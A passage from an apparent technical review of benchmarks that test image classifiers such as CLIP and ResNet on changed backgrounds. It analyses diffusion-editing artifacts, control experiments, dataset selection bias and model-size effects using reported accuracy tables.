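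Both LANCE and ObjectCompose use Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed images. Its autoencoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position on a smaller grid. The diffusion model then edits that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Since the decoder redraws the entire image, even an object that the model didn't edit can end up with slightly different fur or lettering.

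In ObjectCompose, the mask has to fit the same coarse grid. A whisker two pixels wide shares its grid position with the background around it, so the mask cannot separate them exactly. This affects small objects most because a larger share of their area is at the edge. A square object 96 pixels wide covers 144 grid positions, and 44 of them (31%) are on its border. For a square 320 pixels wide, the share is only 10%. This is another reason to choose large objects, as Malik and colleagues did, and it means their results may not apply to small ones.

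The autoencoder's compression alone is probably not the main cause of the drop, since LANCE's reconstructions also pass through an autoencoder and barely lowered accuracy. Serious damage is more likely when the generator draws new content next to the object or moves parts of the picture to fit a changed caption.

### Objects that grow beyond their masks

An inpainting model given a masked dog and a prompt that mentions a dog may extend the dog's back past the edge of the mask or paint another dog beside it. The dog's original pixels could be intact in both cases, so comparing the masked region before and after editing would not reveal the change.

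Malik and colleagues acknowledge that small objects sometimes grew, but they don't report how often. One of their other results gives a rough indication. They ran the segmentation model FastSAM again on the edited pictures and compared each new object mask with the original one, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both masks}}{\text{area in at least one mask}}$$

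A value of 1 means the masks are identical. If the dog doubles in size, or FastSAM marks a second dog of the same size along with the first, the value falls to 0.5. The accuracy drops in the table are averages for the seven supervised classifiers on the full ImageNet-B.

| Background | IoU of at least 0.8 (% of pictures) | IoU below 0.2 (% of pictures) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
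| Class label | 64.92 | 8.10 | 2.41 |
| Caption | 69.56 | 5.70 | 6.12 |
| Colour | 89.65 | 1.65 | 13.06 |
| Texture | 91.02 | 2.11 | 18.02 |

The generator extending or duplicating the object is a plausible cause of many poor matches, although Malik and colleagues present these figures as failures of FastSAM. FastSAM did worst on the prompts that name or describe the object, which are also the ones most likely to make the generator extend or duplicate it. If strange surroundings had confused FastSAM, it should have done worst on distorted textures and vivid colours.

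Another explanation is that ordinary scenes contain more things for FastSAM to select by mistake, while a plain red background makes any object easy to outline. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by asking people to outline the object in a sample of edited pictures, or by using prompts that describe an ordinary place without mentioning the object.

Class-label backgrounds have the worst mask matches in the table but the smallest accuracy drop, so a poor match doesn't necessarily make a picture hard to classify. A dog with an extra dog behind it is still easy to recognise as a dog. This artifact can therefore raise accuracy and hide some of the harm done by the new background.

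### Checks on the overall look of the pictures

The objects in a set of edited pictures could all be intact while the set as a whole looked unlike ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet-E for such a shift in four ways. One was the Fréchet inception distance (FID) mentioned earlier, which compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features that an Inception network computes for each collection:

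$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term of the distance measures how far apart the average pictures are, and the second measures how differently the collections vary around those averages. ImageNet-E's advantage over ImageNet-9 (15.57 against 34.99) applies only to its random swaps. The two datasets also differ in their mix of classes, which can change the distance even if both editing methods are flawless.

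ImageNet-E's changes of object size allow a closer comparison. The distance from ImageNet was 50.64 when Li and colleagues pasted the resized object onto its background, and 32.59 when the diffusion editor blended the two. Because the task was the same in both cases, this is better evidence that diffusion produces more natural pictures than pasting does.

FID values from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the photographs and the number of images. LANCE scored 55.4 in its own paper and 88.51 when Malik and colleagues ran it on their photographs. A lower FID also doesn't reliably mean a smaller accuracy drop. ObjectCompose's colour backgrounds score 31.65 and its class-label backgrounds 35.05, yet the colour backgrounds lowered the accuracy of supervised classifiers by more than five times as many points.

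Two other checks, Energy and GradNorm, score each picture separately. Both use a classifier to judge whether a picture resembles the data it learned from. The Energy method combines the classifier's raw class scores $z_i$, and a higher value counts as more familiar:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i(x)}$$

GradNorm measures the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the difference between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform guess over all classes. Familiar pictures tend to produce larger gradients. On both measures, scores for ImageNet-E overlapped more with scores for ordinary ImageNet than scores for other altered datasets did. Li and colleagues do not name the classifier they used.

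Neither score depends on whether the classifier's prediction is correct. A picture with a damaged plunger and a convincing tennis racket could get a high Energy score because the evidence for "tennis racket" is strong. These checks can flag pictures that are unlike the classifier's training data, but they cannot confirm that the labelled object is still intact after editing.

The fourth check uses batch normalisation in a ResNet-50. At many points in the network, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each feature and divides by a stored standard deviation, both estimated during training. Batch-norm adaptation replaces these stored values with ones computed from the test pictures. If the test pictures are all a little hazier than the training photographs, for example, this can undo much of the haze's effect on the features.

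Adaptation barely changed accuracy on ImageNet-E. Accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.33% on busier backgrounds and from 65.21% to 65.14% on pictures with a randomly repositioned object. The change on ordinary ImageNet was similarly small, from 76.15% to 76.13%. A uniform shift in the network's features is therefore unlikely to have caused ResNet-50's errors. The test would not detect faults that differ between pictures, such as a missing antenna on one insect and an extra leg on another, because they need not change the average features of the whole set.

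FID uses a network trained on ImageNet, the adaptation test uses an ImageNet classifier, and Energy and GradNorm probably do too. All these checks therefore give little information about how the pictures affect CLIP, which loses almost four times as much accuracy on reconstructions as the supervised classifiers do.

### Can CLIP notice the editing without changing its answer?

CLIP's features might contain traces of the generator, but that alone would not lower its accuracy. Suppose the editor adds the same vector $d$ to every picture's embedding. With class-sentence embeddings $g_i$ and $g_j$ scaled to length 1, the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ then changes in proportion to

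$$d \cdot (g_i - g_j)$$

up to a rescaling that affects all classes equally. If $d$ is equally similar to both sentences, the difference is zero and their order stays the same. A separate detector could still use $d$ to tell generated pictures from photographs. The traces affect classification only if they bring a picture closer to some class sentences than to others. A glossy, artificial look might do this for "balloon" or "comic book", for example, more than for "sparrow".

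LANCE's reconstruction control provides some evidence of how much the editing itself lowers accuracy. Stable Diffusion's decoder produced every pixel of the reconstructed images, but any traces it left barely affected which class CLIP chose. This result covers 15 classes and one generator. ImageNet-E uses a different diffusion model that works directly on pixels, and its reconstructions lowered CLIP's accuracy by several points.

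### Generated surroundings that make the object easier

Editing can also raise accuracy. When Malik and colleagues prompted ObjectCompose with only the class name, CLIP was more accurate on the edited pictures than on the original photographs. The table gives averages on ImageNet-B<sub>1000</sub>, with the change in percentage points.

| Models | Original accuracy (%) | Change, class label | Change, caption |
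|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, average of seven | 97.71 | −3.01 | −6.63 |
| CLIP, average of seven | 77.43 | +4.16 | −5.94 |
| EVA-CLIP, average of seven | 91.74 | −0.08 | −7.77 |

All seven CLIP models improved, with gains ranging from 1.0 point for ViT-L/14 to 5.9 points for ResNet-50. On the full ImageNet-B, the average gain was 3.80 points, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of the 1,000 photographs.

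Malik and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because a CLIP text encoder guides the generator. This is especially plausible because the prompts are nearly identical to the class sentences that zero-shot CLIP compares with the picture, so they effectively steer the generator towards the correct class.

A caption helps CLIP less directly than a class label does, because a caption that mentions only "a small dog on the grass" doesn't name the exact breed. Nothing in it steers the generated background towards CLIP's sentence for that breed rather than the sentences for similar breeds. CLIP's accuracy differs by 10.1 points between class-label and caption backgrounds, although the objects and the editor are the same. The wording of the prompt can therefore affect accuracy more than the editing does on average.

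EVA-CLIP also learned from captions, but it gained nothing from the class-label backgrounds. It had less room to improve, since it already classified almost 92% of the originals correctly. The supervised classifiers had even less room, and they lost 3 points. In all three groups, the result probably combines a benefit from helpful backgrounds with a loss from editing artifacts. A change close to zero, like EVA-CLIP's, could mean both effects are small or they cancel out.

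The same advantage may have raised CLIP's score on ImageNet-D's unfiltered pool. CLIP may benefit from a typical object even when the prompt also names an unusual place, and this may make it seem less sensitive to backgrounds than it is.

### When the label no longer fits

LANCE's caption filter removes edits that resemble the class label, but other edits can still make the label wrong indirectly. One photograph showed a typewriter and had the label "space bar". The language model changed "typewriter" to "painting", and the edit passed the filter because it had little in common with "space bar". Paintings don't usually have space bars, so a classifier could identify the edited picture correctly and still be marked wrong.

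Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 caption edits by hand and found that the filter missed a harmful edit in only 1.6% of cases. That figure covers just the text, and a text filter can't detect if the generator removes the object while following a harmless caption.

Comparing top-1 with top-5 accuracy gives a rough idea of how far the right class has fallen in a model's ranking. On LANCE's edited pictures, CLIP's top-1 accuracy drops by 8.0 points, but its top-5 accuracy drops by only 2.6. In many of the additional errors, the right class probably still ranked among the top five, as would happen if a similar class or a second object had overtaken it. ConvNeXt loses 4.2 points in top-1 accuracy and 3.6 in top-5, so it makes fewer additional errors, but a smaller share of them are near misses. This comparison cannot show whether a label is wrong, since a model can rank a clearly visible object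 sixth.

Malik and colleagues tried to rule out unwanted objects as a cause of the drop by changing the sentences that describe each class to the model. Their largest EVA-CLIP model scored 95.84% on the original ImageNet-B photographs and 88.33% on colour backgrounds. When they added the background to the sentences, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy rose to 92.95%, recovering 4.62 of the 7.51 points lost.

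They conclude that unwanted objects did not cause the loss. This is reasonable for the part of the loss that was recovered by mentioning the background, because doing so doesn't remove a second object from the picture. A likely explanation is that vivid colours had favoured a few classes, and that this advantage shrank once every class sentence mentioned the colours. The argument holds only if all 1,000 class sentences included the extra phrase, which the description leaves unclear. If only the correct class's sentence included it, the higher score would mostly come from the hint about the right answer.

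Damaged objects or wrong labels could still account for some of the remaining 2.89 points. Malik and colleagues inspected the misclassified pictures by hand and found that complex patterns caused the errors more often than added objects did. But they inspected pictures with colour backgrounds, whose prompts don't mention the object. Prompts that use captions or class labels are more likely to produce a second object, so the finding may not hold for them. As evidence that their generator follows prompts faithfully, the researchers also say that models do about as well on the caption backgrounds as on the originals, but their own results show losses of about 6 to 8 points there.

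### Training on the generator's pictures

If part of the drop comes from the images' unfamiliar look, training on images from the same generator should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test for ImageNet-D, although they designed it to see whether generated images make useful training data. Their training set, Synthetic-easy, consisted of images that the surrogate models had classified correctly.

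The researchers took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training for ten epochs (passes through the data). One version also received 111,098 Synthetic-easy images. Another received the same number of extra ImageNet photographs, with the same number in each class. The photographs serve as a control because extra examples of the tested classes can raise accuracy by themselves. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

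| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Synthetic-easy | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the generated images raises accuracy by 19.26 points on ImageNet-D, but by only 4.61 points on ObjectNet's real photographs. Compared with training on extra ImageNet photographs, the gains are 17.46 and 1.34 points. Nearly all the benefit specific to the generated images is therefore limited to other images from the same generator.

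When ResNet-18 was trained with extra photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet-D was 49 points below its accuracy on ImageNet. When it was trained with extra generated images instead, the difference was 29 points. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the generator's images contributed a good deal to the network's very low score, unless the generated training images had taught it to ignore backgrounds.

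The generated pictures may have taught the model to rely somewhat less on backgrounds, since they showed the objects in many different places. If this were the main thing it learned, it should also have improved considerably on ObjectNet, but the gain there was small. That is evidence against a general improvement. It doesn't exclude a narrower one, because ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, and generated pictures of typical objects would be poor preparation for those.

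The network could also have learned how Stable Diffusion draws a backpack, or what the places in the prompts look like. The training and test images were generated from the same prompts, so a wheat field in the training set could help with a wheat field in the test. Training another network on images generated from prompts that name only the object, not a place, would separate these possibilities. If its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose nearly as much, the varied backgrounds would not have been the main source of the gain.

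Even after this training, the network misclassified 72% of ImageNet-D, so the look of generated images cannot explain all of the errors. The rest could come from the selection of images that models had already misclassified, as well as from the backgrounds.

### Controls for a sound test

Most of these problems become manageable if the tester makes several versions of every photograph and compares the right pair. Using ImageNet-E's masks and an inpainting model, for example, the versions could be:

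1. the original photograph
2. the photograph after compression and decoding, with no diffusion steps
3. a reconstruction with as much added noise as the real edits
4. a new background that suits the object
5. a new background that doesn't suit it

The drop in accuracy from version 1 to version 2 measures the effect of the autoencoder, and the further drop in version 3 measures the effect of redrawing. The main result is accuracy on version 4 minus accuracy on version 5, which is the best estimate of reliance on context because both versions went through the same editing. Xiao and colleagues used this approach in ImageNet-9, but the diffusion benchmarks mostly omit it.

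The prompts should describe only the place. For a duck, "a pond with reeds" and "an office with a carpet" would work, but "a duck on a pond" could add a second duck to the image and make the object easier for CLIP to identify. The two backgrounds should be similar in brightness and texture. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure the effect of clutter, or how well the object stands out.

Pasting the original object's pixels back into versions 3 to 5 keeps the object identical. This can leave a visible seam, but all three versions will have it. The tester should then segment the images again, or have people outline the object, to find cases where it now extends beyond the mask. Each prompt also needs several random seeds, because one bad image can turn a correct answer into an error.

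People should label a random sample from every version without being told the intended class, which avoids the weaknesses of ImageNet-D's yes-or-no questions. If they fail more often to name the object in version 5 than in version 4, some of the accuracy difference comes from pictures that are also hard for people. The tester should report results with and without those pictures, because removing the failures from one version alone would bias the comparison again.

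## Checks with photographs and rendered scenes

Classifiers also lose accuracy when the surroundings change in ordinary photographs and game-engine scenes. These images contain no diffusion artifacts, so such artifacts are not the only cause of the failures on edited pictures. The tests give conflicting results on whether CLIP or supervised classifiers are more robust to these changes.

### CounterAnimal: one species, two settings

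Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each chosen ImageNet animal and removed those with wrong labels or largely hidden animals. They then labelled each background by hand, using categories such as grass, water, snow and sky.

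A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the image-text collection LAION-400M classified the photographs against all 1,000 ImageNet class names. For each animal, the "easy" group contained photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the "hard" group contained those with the background on which it was least accurate. Wang and colleagues kept only the 45 animal classes for which accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, leaving 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

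The selecting model's accuracy, averaged over the classes, falls from 67.1% to 37.0%. This 30-point drop overstates the effect, because the same photographs were used to define the groups and to measure the difference. The other 27 CLIP models in the paper lose 16.6 points on average, and 15 supervised classifiers lose 14.0.

Wang and colleagues also searched LAION-5B, a larger collection, for these animals and counted how often each background appeared in the top 100 results. For 36 of the 44 animals in their table, the easy background was more common than the hard one. This supports the idea that CLIP does better on backgrounds that often appeared with the animal in its training data.

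The two groups also contain different individual animals, often in different poses. A flamingo in the sky is usually flying, so its outline differs from that of one standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise this problem in *Concept Regions Matter* and trace only a small share of the errors in either group to the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object with a mask. For two large models, the gap between the groups barely changed, staying at about 10% for one and 6% for the other, so the background can't be the only cause.

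### How the choice of groups affects the comparison

Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised models are more robust than CLIP to the background cues in CounterAnimal. However, they used a CLIP model to select the groups, which biases the test towards backgrounds that CLIP handles poorly. To check the effect of this bias, they built a second version, CounterAnimal-I, using a supervised ResNet-50 to select the groups. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised models of the same type. None of the models in the table was used to select either set of groups.

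| Model | Training | Drop, CLIP's groups (points) | Drop, ResNet-50's groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-101 | supervised | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | supervised | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The CLIP models lose 5.5 to 8 points more than their supervised counterparts with CLIP's groups, but 1.5 to 3 points less with ResNet-50's groups. The original result is therefore weak evidence that supervised models rely less on backgrounds in general.

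The reversal comes mostly from the supervised models, whose drops rise by 7 to 9 points, while CLIP's drops are similar in both versions. Backgrounds that hurt ResNet-50 seem to hurt CLIP too, but many that hurt CLIP do less harm to supervised models. Averaged over the two versions, CLIP loses 2.5 points more than the supervised model for ViT-B/16. A fairer design would use both kinds of model to choose the groups on half of the photographs, then measure the drops on the other half.

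The selection also depended on one sentence, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 sentences instead, the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 it hardly changed (16.5 to 16.0). Some other models also did better on the supposedly hard background for individual classes. For example, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised more beavers on grass, the supposedly hard background (85.0%), than in the water (75.7%).

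Many of the extra errors are near misses, since OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses 16.5 points in top-1 accuracy but only 6.5 in top-5.

Two vision-language assistants chose among the 20 names that were most confusing for the selecting model. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 48.0% to 39.7% for MiniGPT-4. Both started from low accuracy, so the drops are large in proportion. LLaVA-1.5 kept 75% of its starting accuracy and MiniGPT-4 kept 83%, the same share as OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the same task.

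### PUG: the same object in 64 rendered scenes

A game engine can put exactly the same object in many places. *PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023) used Unreal Engine, software for making video games and film effects, to place 3D models of objects in 3D scenes.

Their first dataset, PUG: Animals, combines 70 animals with 64 scenes, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, which gives 215,040 pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the scenes until it classified more than 99% of the training pictures correctly. It scored about 80% on the other 14 scenes, although it had seen every animal during training. This is good evidence that new surroundings alone can cause errors.

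Accuracy fell when the training images showed some of the animals in all 64 scenes. The network may have learned to associate the extra scenes with those animals.

PUG: ImageNet tests existing vision models using 724 3D objects, mostly human-made, from 151 ImageNet classes. It changes one factor at a time. For the background test, each object appears in 64 scenes, including a museum, a subway and an ocean floor, while its size, pose and texture stay at their default values.

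Bordes and colleagues report average accuracy over the scenes rather than a drop in accuracy. Their size test provides a rough baseline because it uses the same objects at various sizes in the plainest scene, a salt flat. The BiT model in the table is a convolutional network trained on 300 million images.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | Salt flat, varied sizes (%) | 64 scenes (%) | Difference (points) |
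|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 6.2 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 11.8 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 10.9 |
| BiT | 80.3 | 37.3 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 17.6 |

Most of the drop from ordinary ImageNet accuracy occurs on the salt flat, so the 64 scenes can't have caused it. The 3D models vary in quality, and rendered objects may look unlike the images the classifiers were trained on. Reading 29.5% as ResNet-50's accuracy "under background changes" would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the background.

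The last column is a better guide. The two CLIP models lose about 16 and 18 points there, compared with 6 to 12 for ResNet-50, ViT-L and Swin. BiT loses as much as CLIP, so learning from captions can't be the only reason for large losses.

The baseline isn't exact, because the size test includes very small and very large objects. The scenes also differ in lighting, and some may hide part of the object, since Bordes and colleagues did not filter out such scenes. In a separate test that changed the lighting, mostly to coloured light, CLIP scored 4 to 6% and Swin scored 19%, so some of CLIP's extra loss could come from light falling on the object.

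The researchers also measured how a change of scene moves a picture's embedding $f$. For animal $i$ moving from scene $b$ to scene $b'$, the shift is

$$v_i = f(i, b') - f(i, b)$$

They then calculated the cosine similarity between the embedding shifts of different animals. Across nine vision-language models, the similarity averaged 0.78 for backgrounds, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Moving a penguin from a village square to a restaurant therefore shifts its embedding in much the same direction as moving a cat does. Such a shift can favour the same few class names whatever the animal.

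Adding the new place to the captions should cancel the effect if the text embedding shifts the same way as the image embedding. But the similarity between an image's shift and its caption's shift was only 0.22, so longer captions would probably correct only part of the effect.

### ObjectNet: several changes at once

ObjectNet is a set of household photographs with randomly varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and it shares its classes with ImageNet-D. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) counts 18,574 photographs in those. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best models of the time did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

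ObjectNet has no second photograph of each object from the same angle in its usual place, so nobody can tell how much of that loss in accuracy comes from the background. A chair lying on a bed, for example, is both in an odd place and on its side. The objects also vary more in contrast, scale and occlusion than ImageNet's do, and Li and colleagues point out that the photographs come from a different source.

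Clutter is another possible cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original test for giving models whole scenes with several objects, although they had learned from pictures that mostly show one. A model that answers "pillow" for a chair on a bed may have correctly recognised a pillow in the same picture. The reanalysis therefore used boxes drawn around the labelled objects so that models could classify them separately.

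### Why the rankings reverse

The next table compares a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 with a supervised ViT-B/16 on four tests. The ObjectNet scores come from the ImageNet-D paper, and the drops for ObjectNet and ImageNet-D are relative to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The supervised model's trained weights may differ between tests.

| Test | Pictures | Accuracy, CLIP (%) | Accuracy, supervised (%) | Drop, CLIP | Drop, supervised |
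|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E, busier | edited photographs of animals | 64.73 | 86.95 | 15.28 | 8.43 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | photographs of animals | 56.56 | 74.98 | 16.52 | 9.99 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | generated household objects | 20.64 | 10.49 | 47.31 | 61.65 |
| ObjectNet | photographs of household objects | 54.87 | 34.79 | 13.08 | 37.35 |

CLIP's sensitivity to editing cannot explain the reversal, because the two sets of photographs give conflicting results, and so do the two sets made with diffusion models. Editing does seem to widen the gap on ImageNet-E, where subtracting the reconstruction loss reduces it from 6.85 to 2.80 points. That is close to the 2.5 points left on CounterAnimal after averaging the two ways of choosing groups, though the match may be a coincidence. CLIP may be slightly more sensitive to the backgrounds of animals, but probably by much less than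 either headline comparison suggests.

Closeness to ImageNet is a more promising explanation. ImageNet-E's original images come from ImageNet, which the supervised classifiers were trained on. CounterAnimal's photographs are new, but they are ordinary pictures of ImageNet animals, and the supervised ViT-B/16 classifies 85% of the easy ones correctly. ObjectNet's random angles and cluttered rooms differ much more from the classifiers' training images, which could explain why their accuracy drops so sharply there.

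CLIP might have a similar advantage on ObjectNet if its training data contained near copies of the test photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this for ObjectNet and five other test sets by removing pictures from a LAION training set until it was about as similar to each test set as ImageNet's training photographs are. The largest losses for a CLIP ViT-B/32 were 11% of its accuracy on sketches and 6% on artistic renditions, so the loss on ObjectNet must have been smaller. Even a 6% loss would leave CLIP ViT-B/16 with about 52% accuracy on ObjectNet, far above the supervised model's 35%.

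The kind of object may matter too, since CLIP trails on both animal tests and leads on both household tests. ImageNet has separate classes for many similar animals, and a supervised classifier has learned from labelled examples of each, while CLIP relies on the class name. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists misleading cues better than linear classifiers but does much worse when a class name is ambiguous. PUG: ImageNet doesn't fit a simple split between animals and objects, because it contains mostly human-made objects and CLIP ViT-L/14 still scores slightly below the supervised ViT-L.

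A long list of class names doesn't explain CLIP's larger drop on CounterAnimal. With 20 names instead of 1,000, CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 17.2 points and the supervised model 9.7, so the gap widens slightly. Background effects also appear when models only have to tell two groups apart. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

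### Do scores on edited pictures predict scores on photographs?

Four models with results on both ImageNet-E and CounterAnimal come out in the same order on each.

| Model | ImageNet-E, original accuracy (%) | ImageNet-E, busier (drop) | CounterAnimal (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 4.86 | 8.07 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 95.38 | 8.43 | 9.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 13.35 | 15.37 |
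| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | 15.28 | 16.52 |

This agreement is encouraging, but the models rank in the same order by accuracy on unedited photographs, so a tester could have predicted their ranking on CounterAnimal without editing any pictures.

Effective robustness, which allows for this, is a model's accuracy on hard pictures minus the accuracy expected from its score on easy ones. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) calculated it for 89 models, after sorting the photographs in each class by how strongly they show cues that usually accompany the object. Adversarially trained ResNets scored lowest. This fits the results on edited pictures, where adversarial training made ResNet-50 more vulnerable to swapped and patterned backgrounds. The gaps in accuracy between easy and hard pictures of each class also correlated fairly strongly between pairs of models ($r = 0.69$ on average), which suggests that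 different models tend to struggle with the same classes.

The more recent *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains models on synthetic images to ignore backgrounds, then tests them on CounterAnimal's photographs. In one task, the classifier might learn from ptarmigans only on snow and prairie chickens only on grass, then be tested on both birds with the backgrounds swapped. This tests whether training on synthetic images helps with photographs, not whether scores on the two kinds of image agree.

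Agarwal and colleagues analyse CounterAnimal and provide COVAR, a benchmark with 50 images from each of 33 classes, edited to show 20 backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses an average of 23.8 points on COVAR's new backgrounds, but some classes lose almost nothing and others lose more than 50 points. Photographs of the same 33 classes in similar places would allow a direct comparison. If the edited pictures measure background sensitivity well, the classes that lose most after editing should also lose most in the photographs, and models of similar overall accuracy should rank in the same order on both.

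## How the drop changes with model size, training data and fine-tuning

Larger vision models usually lose less accuracy than smaller ones when the background changes, but few published comparisons change only the size. The larger model often also takes higher-resolution images or was trained on more images. Where size can be separated from these factors, the results are mixed. Increasing size clearly helps DINOv2, but CLIP's transformers benefit more from smaller patches and higher-resolution images than from added size.

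### CLIP on ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for λ = +20, with the random swap for comparison. In a name like ViT-L/14, the letter after the hyphen stands for the size of the network (base or large) and the number is the width of each patch in pixels. RN50 is a ResNet-50, and RN50x64 is a scaled-up version that needs roughly 64 times as much computation. The last row is EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student, a very large convolutional network trained partly on labels that another network assigned to unlabelled photographs.

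| Model | Image width (pixels) | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, busier | Share retained, busier | Drop, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 224 | 72.38 | 16.72 | 76.9% | 21.82 |
| CLIP RN101 | 224 | 73.35 | 14.42 | 80.3% | 19.63 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 448 | 85.66 | 10.79 | 87.4% | 13.44 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 224 | 74.08 | 18.64 | 74.8% | 26.39 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 224 | 80.01 | 15.28 | 80.9% | 20.09 |
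| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 87.61 | 14.46 | 83.5% | 18.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 336 | 88.01 | 12.25 | 86.1% | 16.08 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336, fine-tuned | 336 | 96.97 | 6.18 | 93.6% | 8.09 |
| EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student | 800 | 97.63 | 4.06 | 95.8% | 6.90 |

The seven zero-shot models learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs, so the training data can't explain the differences between them.

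ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same number of layers and the same width, but ViT-B/32 cuts the picture into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196. The smaller patches reduce the drop by 3.4 points on busier backgrounds and 6.3 on random swaps, more than any other step between CLIP's transformers. A larger patch is more likely to contain both animal and background, which may make them harder to separate. Processing four times as many patches also takes much more computation, so finer detail may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

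ViT-L/14 has an image encoder more than three times the size of ViT-B/16's and uses slightly smaller patches. It names the animals in the original photographs 7.6 points more accurately, but busier backgrounds cause nearly as many additional errors, so the drop in accuracy is only 0.8 points smaller.

ViT-L/14-336 is ViT-L/14 after one more pass through the training data with larger images, so comparing the two almost isolates the effect of resolution. The drop is 2.2 points smaller for ViT-L/14-336, but about half of that gain also appears on the reconstruction control. RN101 has more layers than RN50 at the same resolution. Its drop is 2.3 points smaller, and two thirds of that gain also appears on reconstructions.

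RN50x64 loses the fewest points of all the zero-shot models, although it starts with lower accuracy than both versions of ViT-L/14. It also takes the largest input images. Its size, input resolution and convolutional design could each explain the smaller drop.

### Supervised networks of different sizes

In all seven supervised designs that Li and colleagues tested, the larger version lost less accuracy on busier backgrounds. The difference ranged from 0.55 points for the plain vision transformer to 2.33 for ResNeSt, a ResNet with an added attention mechanism. Higher starting accuracy can't fully explain this, because the larger Swin-B did slightly worse than Swin-S on the original images but lost 1.1 fewer points.

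These gains are small compared with the effect of training. The same paper reports two results for ViT-S, presumably from differently trained versions. One version loses 8.98 points and the other 10.64, a difference three times as large as the gain from ViT-S to ViT-B. The version that loses more is slightly more accurate on the original photographs.

The two largest EfficientNets offer a more useful comparison because they break the usual pattern of larger networks taking larger images. EfficientNet-L2 has about seven times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B7, but Li and colleagues tested one version of it on 475-pixel images, while B7 normally takes 600-pixel images. With Noisy Student training, L2 lost 4.51 points on busier backgrounds, less than B7's 6.10, despite its smaller images.

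Increasing L2's input from 475 to 800 pixels reduced its drop from 4.51 to 4.06 points, a difference of only about 20 pictures out of 4,352. Nearly half of that improvement came from slightly lower accuracy on the originals. Li and colleagues conclude that input size matters little. Proportionally, however, L2's 10% reduction is not far from the 15% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. L2 had fewer errors left to remove, and the edited pictures may not contain much detail beyond 475 pixels.

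A larger network can also do worse if it is trained on too little data. In the ImageNet-D results from Zhang and colleagues, the supervised ViT-L/16 was less accurate than ViT-B/16 on both the background images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Vision transformers generally need a lot of training data, so ImageNet alone may not have been enough for ViT-L/16.

### Colour backgrounds: CLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2

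On ObjectCompose's 1,000-photograph subset, the hardest colour prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 18.29 points for CLIP and 11.19 for EVA-CLIP. On all 5,505 photographs, the average drops were 17.94 and 9.93 points. The table gives Malik and colleagues' results for individual models on the full set.

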